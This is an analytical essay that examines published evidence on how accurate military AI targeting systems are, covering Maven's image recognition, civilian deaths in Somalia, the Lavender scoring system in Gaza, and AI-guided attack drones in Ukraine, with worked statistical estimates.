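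No accuracy score for Maven from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Computer vision has improved much since 2017, so the old scores probably understate what current models can do, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Most of the information released since then is about volume. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the Smart System a "C".

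### When the battlefield differs from the training images

A model's score is an average over the images in its test. It can therefore change when the images change, even if the model stays the same. This is how distribution shift lowers accuracy:

overall accuracy = sum of (share of images in each condition × accuracy in that condition)

Suppose a model labels 90 per cent of vehicles correctly in desert but only 40 per cent in snow. If nine-tenths of its test images show desert and the rest show snow, it scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40, or 85 per cent. In a winter campaign where those proportions are reversed, it scores 45 per cent, so the test score is a poor guide to its accuracy there even though it was measured correctly.

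A model may do worse in snow because it learns from anything in an image that helps to predict the label, including the background. If nearly all the people in its training images walked on yellow ground, it may have learned to find people partly by their contrast with that ground. In the Philippines, where the success rate fell to 30 per cent, people walked in front of thick green jungle. Smaller differences can also matter. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said the models in the 2017 trial had trained on video from elsewhere in the Middle East, and that more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals were enough to make a difference.

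Weather can change a place after a model has been trained on images of it. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts like western Iraq's, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco they had noticed a model getting worse as the weather shifted. At sea, spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship.

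Recognition also depends on the sensor's angle of view and the target's condition. A model that has learned what a missile launcher looks like from the side may not recognise it from above. In Ukraine, models struggled with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A missile is wasted if it is fired at a tank that has already been destroyed.

Camouflage and decoys are harder to prepare for than snow, because an enemy chooses them in response to the sensors overhead and can change them when they stop working. Camouflage lowers the detection rate by hiding real targets, while decoys lower the predictive value by adding false ones. More training images may help with both, but only if someone on the ground or with another sensor can confirm which objects were real.

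The usual remedy for distribution shift is to collect images from the new conditions and retrain. This worked to some extent in Ukraine. Maven's models were poor at first because developers had not adapted them to the country, to snow or to tanks. The team gathered satellite images of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv, had companies retrain the models overnight and started to find vehicles. They kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms.

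Those columns were unusually convenient training material because they put large numbers of real targets on open roads. Pictures of an enemy's missiles from every angle are much scarcer. Retraining takes time, and Shanahan stressed the importance of refining a model in the first five days at a new location. A campaign that opens with 1,000 strikes in a day leaves no time for that, although an air force that has photographed a country for years may have done much of the work beforehand.

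### When the confidence score is wrong

Lower accuracy would be less dangerous if a model's confidence fell with it, because operators could then set the doubtful detections aside. In a well-calibrated model, about 90 per cent of the labels given with 90 per cent confidence are right. Testers check this by grouping labels with similar confidence scores and calculating, for each group:

calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of labels that are right

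In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed a test of an experimental targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program performed well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in images from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When the testers switched to a sensor that pointed almost straight down and had the program search for several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

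Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, but he did not think the Air Force should give up on recognition software. The test did not involve Maven, and one test of an experimental program is little evidence of how often such failures happen. Simpson gave round figures, and the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test cannot show how much each contributed.

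Still, the result exposes a weakness in a common safeguard. If a model produces too many false alarms, operators can set it to show only high-confidence detections, which helps when the wrong labels have low confidence scores. In the Air Force test, many wrong labels must have had high scores, so a stricter setting could have left most of them on the screen. Developers can also adjust the scores to match test results, but the adjusted scores may be wrong again in conditions the test did not include.

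### Did recognition reduce civilian harm?

Recognition software could plausibly protect civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, identifies the failure to notice people in the area of fire as one source of harm. Maven once showed how such software could help. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

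Forty seconds can easily be enough time to stop a strike. But the team tested the software on a clip that they knew showed a person. The published account omits how often the model detected people who were not there, and a crew that gets many false warnings may start to ignore them.

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians because the military wrongly believed that the driver of a car, an aid worker, was carrying a bomb. Maven was not used in the strike. One member of the project wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. A good model might have drawn attention to the children near the car, but it is less likely to have corrected the belief about the bomb.

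The vehicle strike near Barisha in 2019 shows how the same ability can endanger people. Barakat and the two men who died, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving about 300 metres from al-Baghdadi's compound. According to Shabibi, American forces had aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. If Maven had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did, the ground commander would have had no detection to act on, and the Qurmos might have lived.

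The US military has not published the label and confidence score the software gave the vehicle, or what else the commander knew. If Barakat's account is right, the fatal mistake was to infer that a vehicle near the raid was hostile. A more accurate detector would not have prevented that mistake and would have been more likely to find the vehicle. The detection at Barisha was a reason to fire, unlike the one in the shepherd's case, which was a reason not to.

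Researchers cannot tell from a few cases whether object recognition reduces harm overall. They would need to compare many strikes and know which ones used AI, and the US military may be unable to tell them. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said afterwards that computer vision had helped to identify targets. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

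When Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, Central Command first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described, which undermines its first answer.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The broadest comparison available is from Somalia, where Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes since 2007. Its investigation with The Intercept compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

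| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 or more |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The remaining 19 extra deaths came from the higher rate per strike.

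That higher rate could partly be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, random variation would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is much too big to be due to chance.

The counts are uncertain. In February 2020, shortly after the second period ended, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' range for all deaths since 2007 as 71 to 139. The minimums for the two periods add up to 104, which is more than the minimum of 71 for the whole 13 years. Airwars may have revised its records since, or the new comparison may include claims that it used to treat as weaker. A later total reported by Common Dreams, 92 to 167 deaths since 2007, also has a minimum below 104.

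Sources also differ on the number of strikes. CounterVortex's *US air-strikes target Shabaab 'encampment'* (2018) gives 45 American strikes for 2018, up to mid-December, and Common Dreams gives 63 for 2019. Their total of 108 is well below Airwars' 153. Strikes that the United States never declared may explain part of the difference. *Back Again* (2023), a study of strikes on the insurgent group al-Shabaab, found 329 likely American strikes in Airwars' data, of which US Africa Command had claimed 245. The rest could be undeclared military strikes, CIA strikes or attacks by someone else.

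Official casualty figures are also a poor basis for comparison. By early 2020 Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia. The Mail & Guardian reports that the Pentagon told Congress its operations there had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, but that Amnesty International then investigated five strikes from 2017 onwards and found at least 14 civilian deaths.

Even with perfect counts, the comparison could not isolate Maven's effect, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the requirement that American forces have near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military increasingly used private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both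 the number of strikes and the harm from each.

The first period therefore mixes about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven. The United States carried out 31 in 2017, compared with 48 in all eight years of the Obama presidency. Comparing those last nine months with the following year would at least place both periods after the main rule change, but it would involve few strikes and still not show which of them used AI.

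Maven could still have contributed to the rise in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But analysts in Somalia stopped using the first models almost immediately, and the Pentagon has not disclosed how many of the 153 strikes involved the software.

The published figures are compatible with Maven having either doubled or halved civilian deaths in the strikes where it was used. Suppose there were 15 such strikes. At the earlier rate, they would have killed about six civilians. If Maven had doubled that number, it would account for about six of the 54 additional deaths. If it had halved the number, about three fewer people would have died, and the total would still have risen steeply.

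Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which fairly describes the Somali data. Those data are not evidence that Maven increased harm either, and the investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed. When asked to respond, Palantir called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its published reply gives no figures to support this.

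## Lavender and the 90 per cent accuracy figure in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, a system called Lavender estimated whether people in Gaza belonged to an armed group, and that it was 90 per cent accurate. Membership of an armed group is harder to check than Maven's labelling of something as a truck, which an analyst can verify by looking at the image.

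The 90 per cent figure comes from six anonymous officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies on the same six officers, so it is not independent confirmation. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation also carried by the NZ Herald, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, three of whom confirmed that Lavender scored individuals.

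### Scoring people and recommending buildings

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed Lavender and trained it on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software identified features those people shared, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of phone number or address. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

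Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, such as tunnels and rocket sites. A former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that analysts had found 50 new targets a year in Gaza without it, and that it produced 100 a day. Dwoskin reports that estimates from other programs fed into Gospel, so Gospel and Lavender are not entirely separate. A new photograph or a soldier on the ground may settle whether a tunnel exists, but there is no equivalent way to check whether someone belongs to a secret organisation.

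In earlier wars, the Israeli army reserved attacks on homes for senior commanders, and officers built a case against each person first. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever their rank. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. Lavender supplied names, and another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a target entered his family's house.

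### Who checked the sample

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. According to The Guardian, the staff who did the checking belonged to Unit 8200, which had built Lavender.

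The 90 per cent figure is a predictive value, which is the right measure for a list of people to attack. If correct, it is also impressive, because picking Gaza residents at random would find a militant about one time in fifty. An army database that became public in 2025 lists 47,653 militants, about 2 per cent of the population.

The officers described two different standards. The staff tested for "affiliation with Hamas", but B. described the other 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The published accounts do not give the exact sample size, the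 threshold in use or the records the staff consulted. They also do not state whether the sample included people from the training data, who would have been unusually easy for the software to label.

### From a few hundred checks to 37,000 people

Four of the officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. If 10 per cent of those labels were wrong, it wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. This is not a count of deaths, and nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

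A sample of a few hundred leaves some uncertainty. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p are correctly labelled, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 300 people were checked and 90 per cent had been marked correctly, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, which gives an estimate of about 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked. With 500 people checked, the range is about 2,700 to 4,700. A sample of this size is therefore quite informative, provided that the checkers were right and the system did not change afterwards.

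B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and that the total number of people marked "changed all the time". As with image recognition, a lower threshold usually means that a larger share of the labels are wrong. Suppose Lavender marked 20,000 people at the threshold the staff tested, with 90 per cent correct, and a lower threshold added 17,000, of whom 60 per cent were correct. The longer list would be 76 per cent correct and contain 8,800 errors, even though the original check was sound.

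The definition of a member can matter even more. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. This taught the software to look for people who communicate like civil servants. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted many of those people as correct identifications. In the table, only the 90 per cent is a reported figure, and the other numbers are illustrative, based on a sample of 300.

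| What counts as a correct label | Correct out of 300 | Share | Errors among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation with Hamas, including police and ministry staff | 270 | 90% | 3,700 |
| Member of an armed wing, past or present | 210 | 70% | 11,100 |
| Active member of an armed wing today | 180 | 60% | 14,800 |

The size of the list offers a rough check on the 90 per cent figure. At that accuracy, the list of 37,000 would have included 33,300 real militants. The Guardian gives a pre-war estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing, so even if Lavender had found every Hamas fighter, at least 3,300 people on the list would have had to belong to Islamic Jihad. The army's later database has about 12,700 Islamic Jihad names and a higher count for Hamas than the Guardian's estimate. On the database's figures, Lavender would have needed to find 70 per cent of all militants. That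 is possible, but a lot to expect when the army had not been tracking the junior ones.

### Checking without a reliable truth

Unlike the developers who tested Maven's models, Lavender's checkers had no reliable answers to compare its labels with, because the army was using the software to identify junior members it did not know. They could check the labels against other intelligence, but that intelligence might rest on the same phone records. If it did, agreement between Lavender and the checkers would be no more independent than agreement between the neighbouring Patriot radars in 2003. Dwoskin found that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a conclusion came from a person or an algorithm, and one former official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew.

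Errors by the checkers could easily outweigh the sampling error. If they noticed only half of the wrong labels and measured an error rate of 10 per cent, the real rate would be 20 per cent, or 7,400 people. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Checkers who confirmed only that the phone's known owner belonged to Hamas would have missed all of these mistakes.

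The army's database may be the closest thing to an independent standard. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that intelligence staff compiled it from internal documents taken from the two groups, which the journalists could not verify. In principle, someone could count how many of the people Lavender marked appear in the database. No such comparison is public, and one would be partly circular because, according to Dwoskin, being named in Hamas files could raise a person's Lavender score.

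The database also suggests an upper limit on deaths caused by wrong labels. According to Middle East Eye, the database listed 7,330 militants as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. If that count was complete and 90 per cent of the marked men the army killed were militants, the army killed at most about 990 people it had wrongly marked. A higher error rate or an incomplete count would raise that limit. The military told some outlets that the figures did not match the data in its systems, though it had confirmed that the database exists. Still, if +972's estimate that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians is even roughly right, wrong labels explain only a small part of the toll.

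### When the label is right

Most of the civilians who died in strikes on marked men were probably never on a list. One officer, A., gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 such houses and kills everyone inside. If 90 per cent of the labels are correct, 900 of the 11,000 dead are militants, or 8.2 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent if every label is correct. Perfect identification would hardly change the militants' share of the dead, because most of the deaths result from the decision to attack the men at home.

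Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF replied that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually. Whether an attack is lawful depends on that assessment as well as on who the target is. Dwoskin reports that some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people they attacked were still active members of Hamas. Sometimes the target was not at home when the bomb fell.

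The civilian estimates were also flawed. For a campaign against about 50 buildings, one unit used phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were in a district, then divided that figure by the district's normal population to estimate the share of residents who remained. The software showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that such tools could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that an area was empty, especially after Israel cut Gaza's electricity.

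### Suchman's argument about precision

Lucy Suchman, a professor emerita at Lancaster University, argues that the promise of precision hides untested assumptions about who is a threat. People easily take a precise strike as a sign that the target was correctly identified. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, she adds that the US and allied militaries do not publish the details needed to assess whether their threat predictions are valid.

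One of the IDF's replies to the Lavender report fits her argument. Asked about the use of unguided bombs on family homes, the IDF said that pilots used them in a way that ensures "a high level of precision". This addresses where the bombs land but not who is in the house.

Gaza is an awkward example in other respects. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against the junior militants whom Lavender marked, to save expensive ones, so their confidence in the targets did not come from precise delivery. They relied on the 90 per cent figure, which came from an attempt, however weak, to test identification. Suchman also cites an investigation of predictive policing software in which fewer than 1 per cent of predictions matched reported crimes. But forecasting a crime is a different task from judging whether someone already belongs to a group, so that result is a poor guide to Lavender's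 accuracy.

Precise delivery can also save lives. In A.'s example, a bomb that destroyed only one floor might spare the families on the others, which a more accurate label would not do. But this benefit may disappear. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that unintended deaths rose as Israeli bombs became more accurate, because precision became an argument for using more force. That would resemble Somalia, where most of the increase in deaths came from the number of strikes. This pattern does not show that precision caused the extra strikes, and in Gaza the government's demand for heavier bombing is at least as good an explanation.

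### The denials and the 20 seconds

The IDF rejects the officers' description of Lavender. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that an analyst must independently verify each target.

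The IDF's denial that it uses AI for prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. Like the IDF, he stressed that people make the decisions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

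The length of the human check is also disputed. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the person was a man, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women. This check could not detect when Lavender had wrongly marked a civilian man.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They cite Dwoskin, whose findings only partly support them. She reports that vetting targets from Gospel and Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, which contradicts the claim that every review took only seconds. But she also reports that the army cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender label from two pieces to one, and that some soldiers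 attacked people without any corroboration. At certain times, she reports, the only requirement was that the target was male, which agrees with B's account.

Practices probably varied between units and over time. The officers disagree about when the mass attacks happened. One, E., said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two, which would mean the attacks were ending just as the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said the target list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

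Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are right that commanders, not the software, chose how much error to accept. That choice also limited how thorough the checks could be. Dwoskin puts the staff of the targeting centre at about 300. If they divided a list of 37,000 people equally, spending 20 seconds on each name would take each staff member about 40 minutes. Spending three minutes on each would take about six hours, and spending five hours on each would take more than 50 twelve-hour days. The staff could check each name on a list that long for a few minutes, but they could not build the kind of case that officers used to build against each target.

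### New testimony and replies in 2026

In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted that about 70,000 people had died in Gaza, after disputing such figures throughout the fighting. Ben Daniel writes that the army's deputy chief of staff described all the dead as terrorists. That would be over 20,000 more people than the army's own database lists as militants, living and dead.

In September Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's shorthand for collateral damage. It draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*. That is more than the six officers interviewed in 2024, but Abraham is behind both investigations and the witnesses are again anonymous.

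The IDF rejected the film's allegations on 11 September and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the army. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* notes that the IDF had not yet seen the film. i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports that on 24 September a military official said targeting has seven stages and all the witnesses worked in the first, with no access to the rest. This seems to conflict with the earlier doubt about whether they had served. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026) reports that a week later the military also denied that it let AI select targets or ignored the results of strikes.

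If the official is right, later reviewers may have removed many wrong names without the witnesses knowing. The IDF could support this by publishing how many of Lavender's names reviewers rejected at each later stage, and why. Many rejections would be good evidence that people caught the software's errors, but few rejections could mean either that Lavender made few errors or that reviewers trusted its labels.

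## AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine

Drones that steer themselves in the last stretch of flight provide the strongest field evidence that AI can make weapons more accurate. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at CSIS and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that self-steering software raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures appear in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar's estimate concerns how often attacks hit, whereas the scores for Maven and Lavender measured how well software labels things.

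### How the software holds on to a target

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft whose pilots steer by watching live video from an onboard camera. An ordinary FPV drone needs a working radio link until impact, but it often fails just before then. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link holds, the signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 22 to 33 metres in that time.

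With terminal guidance, the pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and locks the software onto it. One program then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. If the pilot locks on before the drone enters the jammed zone, losing the link no longer ends the attack. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that the software typically flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres. In at least one widely used system, the pilot can make small corrections while the link lasts.

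### From seven drones per hit to between one and two

If every attack has the same chance of success, then:

average drones per hit = 1 / success rate

A hit takes about seven drones on average at a hit rate of 15 per cent, the middle of Bondar's lower range, and between one and two at 75 per cent. The last column of the table shows how many drones a commander would need for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit.

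| | Success rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV drone | 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| Ordinary FPV drone, highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| AI-guided drone | 75% | 1.3 | 2 |

The calculation treats each attack as independent, but a jammer that brings down the first drone will probably bring down the second. Crews with ordinary drones may therefore need more of them than calculated against a well-defended target. Bondar compares one or two AI-guided drones per target with eight or nine ordinary ones. Fewer attempts also give the enemy less chance to locate the crew.

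Very few drones had this software when Bondar made her estimate. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it produced nearly two million drones in total. The purchase equals about 0.5 per cent of that output, although Bondar told Breaking Defense that the true number of AI-enhanced drones might be much higher. If those 10,000 hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, the overall success rate would rise only from 15 to 15.3 per cent.

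Bondar thought Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense calculated that this would bring "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is far too high based on its own figures. If half of all drones become three or four times as likely to hit and the total stays the same, there will be 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. A twelvefold increase would also require about five or six times as many drones.

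### How good the estimate is

Bondar's estimate comes from interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. That is better evidence than one company's brochure, since some of these people use the drones in combat. But others sell them, and they may all be repeating a number that came from a developer.

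Bondar's figures are also imprecise. She says AI guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which matches her ranges for success rates only if ordinary drones succeed about 20 per cent of the time. If they succeed 10 per cent of the time, AI guidance makes a strike seven to eight times as likely to succeed.

How much AI guidance helps depends heavily on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. AI guidance at 75 per cent succeeds a little less than twice as often as a skilled pilot at 40 per cent.

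"Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, doubts that AI guidance has any advantage over the best pilots. *Forbes*, a Euromaidan Press summary of reporting by the technology journalist David Hambling, reports that developers claim an 80 per cent hit rate, but Michael said that a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment can reach the same level.

His claim may seem to contradict the 30 to 50 per cent that operators gave CSIS, but jamming could explain the difference. Hambling reported that it brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. The overall rate is:

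success rate = share of flights in which the link holds × share of those flights that hit

If the link holds half the time and a skilled pilot then hits 80 per cent of the time, the overall rate is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, in the middle of the range for skilled pilots. On these figures, the software aims no better than a skilled pilot, and its advantage is that it keeps working when the link is jammed. An average pilot who succeeds 15 per cent of the time overall would hit only 30 per cent of the time with a working link, so the software would also make up for that pilot's lack of skill. This benefits an army short of experienced pilots. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in a day or less.

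It is also unclear whether the 70–80 per cent refers to all launches or only to drones that lock on to a target. If jamming brings down half the drones before their pilots can lock on, an 80 per cent success rate after lock-on means that only 40 per cent of launches succeed. Bondar's figure of one or two drones per target suggests that she means all launches. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian developer who said in May 2025 that forces were struggling to get quadcopters with this software within range of a target. Another manufacturer blamed Russian jamming along the front line, which breaks the connection soon after launch.

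Ukrainian forces define success loosely for AI-guided drones, which they expect to land within a "reasonable radius". Such a drone will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily its weakest point. A good pilot can aim for the thin armour at the rear of a turret. As an invented example, suppose that AI guidance hits with 75 out of 100 drones and disables the target in 40 per cent of those hits, while a skilled pilot hits with 40 and disables the target in 75 per cent. Both disable 30 targets, so a higher hit rate need not mean that more tanks are disabled.

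Michael's unit tried AI guidance "a couple of times" and found the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, and finding targets was especially hard in summer. Hambling added that the software had trouble following soldiers in woodland and that most FPV cameras have low resolution. Michael still thought it could be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

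A few trials cannot refute Bondar's estimate. If a unit flies ten drones and seven hit, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Michael's evidence about when the lock works is more useful. Pilots who use the lock only on clear targets will report a high success rate, while pilots with ordinary drones may also be attacking difficult targets.

### The technology in 2025 and 2026

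In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. The developer it cited called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on front-line drones. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Manufacturers had given CSIS much better figures a few months earlier. One said its system locks on from a kilometre away and can hit targets moving at 64 kilometres an hour. Good cameras, open ground and large targets might explain part of the difference, but the manufacturers may also have been optimistic about their own products.

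Russia had similar problems. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, lock on to an armoured vehicle, then turn aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reported that Russia had apparently abandoned the lock-on feature afterwards, but Hambling found that the faults seemed to have been fixed and that Russian crews used it in about a third of Lancet attacks.

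Meanwhile, both sides turned to fibre-optic drones, which receive the pilot's commands through a long, thin cable that radio jamming doesn't affect. This much simpler technology solves the same problem as AI guidance and leaves a person in control until impact. AI guidance may therefore be less valuable to a unit that can get fibre-optic drones than a comparison with jammed radio drones alone would suggest.

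AI guidance has since become more common. Charter 97's *NYT*, which relays New York Times reporting from January 2026, describes growing front-line use of drones that complete an attack without a pilot's help. By August, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), machine vision was being used on a large scale to lock on to targets an operator had chosen. In a more recent Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian armed forces, one speaker said that AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when the operator may not see it at all. That is twice the distance the developer called too far in 2025.

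The institute's assessment was probably right when it appeared, but it is now out of date on how widely armies use the technology. The newer accounts give no hit rates, so they do not update Bondar's estimate. Wider use suggests that soldiers or their ministries find AI guidance worth having, but it may be worth having even if it only doubles the success rate.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI guidance improves hit rates when a person has already chosen the target, the target stands out from its surroundings, and the drone gets close enough to lock on. The gain is largest when jamming or an inexperienced pilot would otherwise have caused a miss, and there may be none for a skilled pilot with a clear link.

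### Keeping hold of a target and choosing one

Software that tracks a target has to find, in each new frame, an object that a person pointed out seconds earlier, in the same light and from a similar angle. It does not need to identify the object. Software that chooses a target has to determine whether anything in view belongs to a category on its list. Distribution shift and decoys, which caused trouble for Maven, matter much more for that task. A drone that loses its lock may hit debris, but one whose software picks the wrong object may accurately hit a civilian vehicle.

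Some Ukrainian products already help choose targets. The company ZIR makes software that can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, along with civilian cars and minivans. Soldiers near the front also travel in ordinary cars, so an army has reason to want software that recognises cars, but the software cannot tell from a car's shape who is inside.

Even when a person chooses the target, a higher hit rate makes the choice matter more, because a mistaken choice is more likely to end in a hit. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, ten of them at civilian vehicles they have mistaken for military ones. At a 15 per cent success rate, they hit 13 or 14 military vehicles and one or two civilian ones. At 75 per cent, they hit 67 or 68 military vehicles and seven or eight civilian ones. Five times as many civilian vehicles are hit, although they are still 10 per cent of all hits.

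AI guidance could reduce the danger to civilians if the army used it to launch fewer drones. Twenty drones with a 75 per cent hit rate would produce the same 15 hits as 100 drones with a 15 per cent hit rate, with five misses instead of 85. A drone that misses may explode somewhere nobody intended. As in Somalia and Gaza, the effect on civilians depends partly on whether the force uses the improvement to fire fewer weapons or to attack more often.

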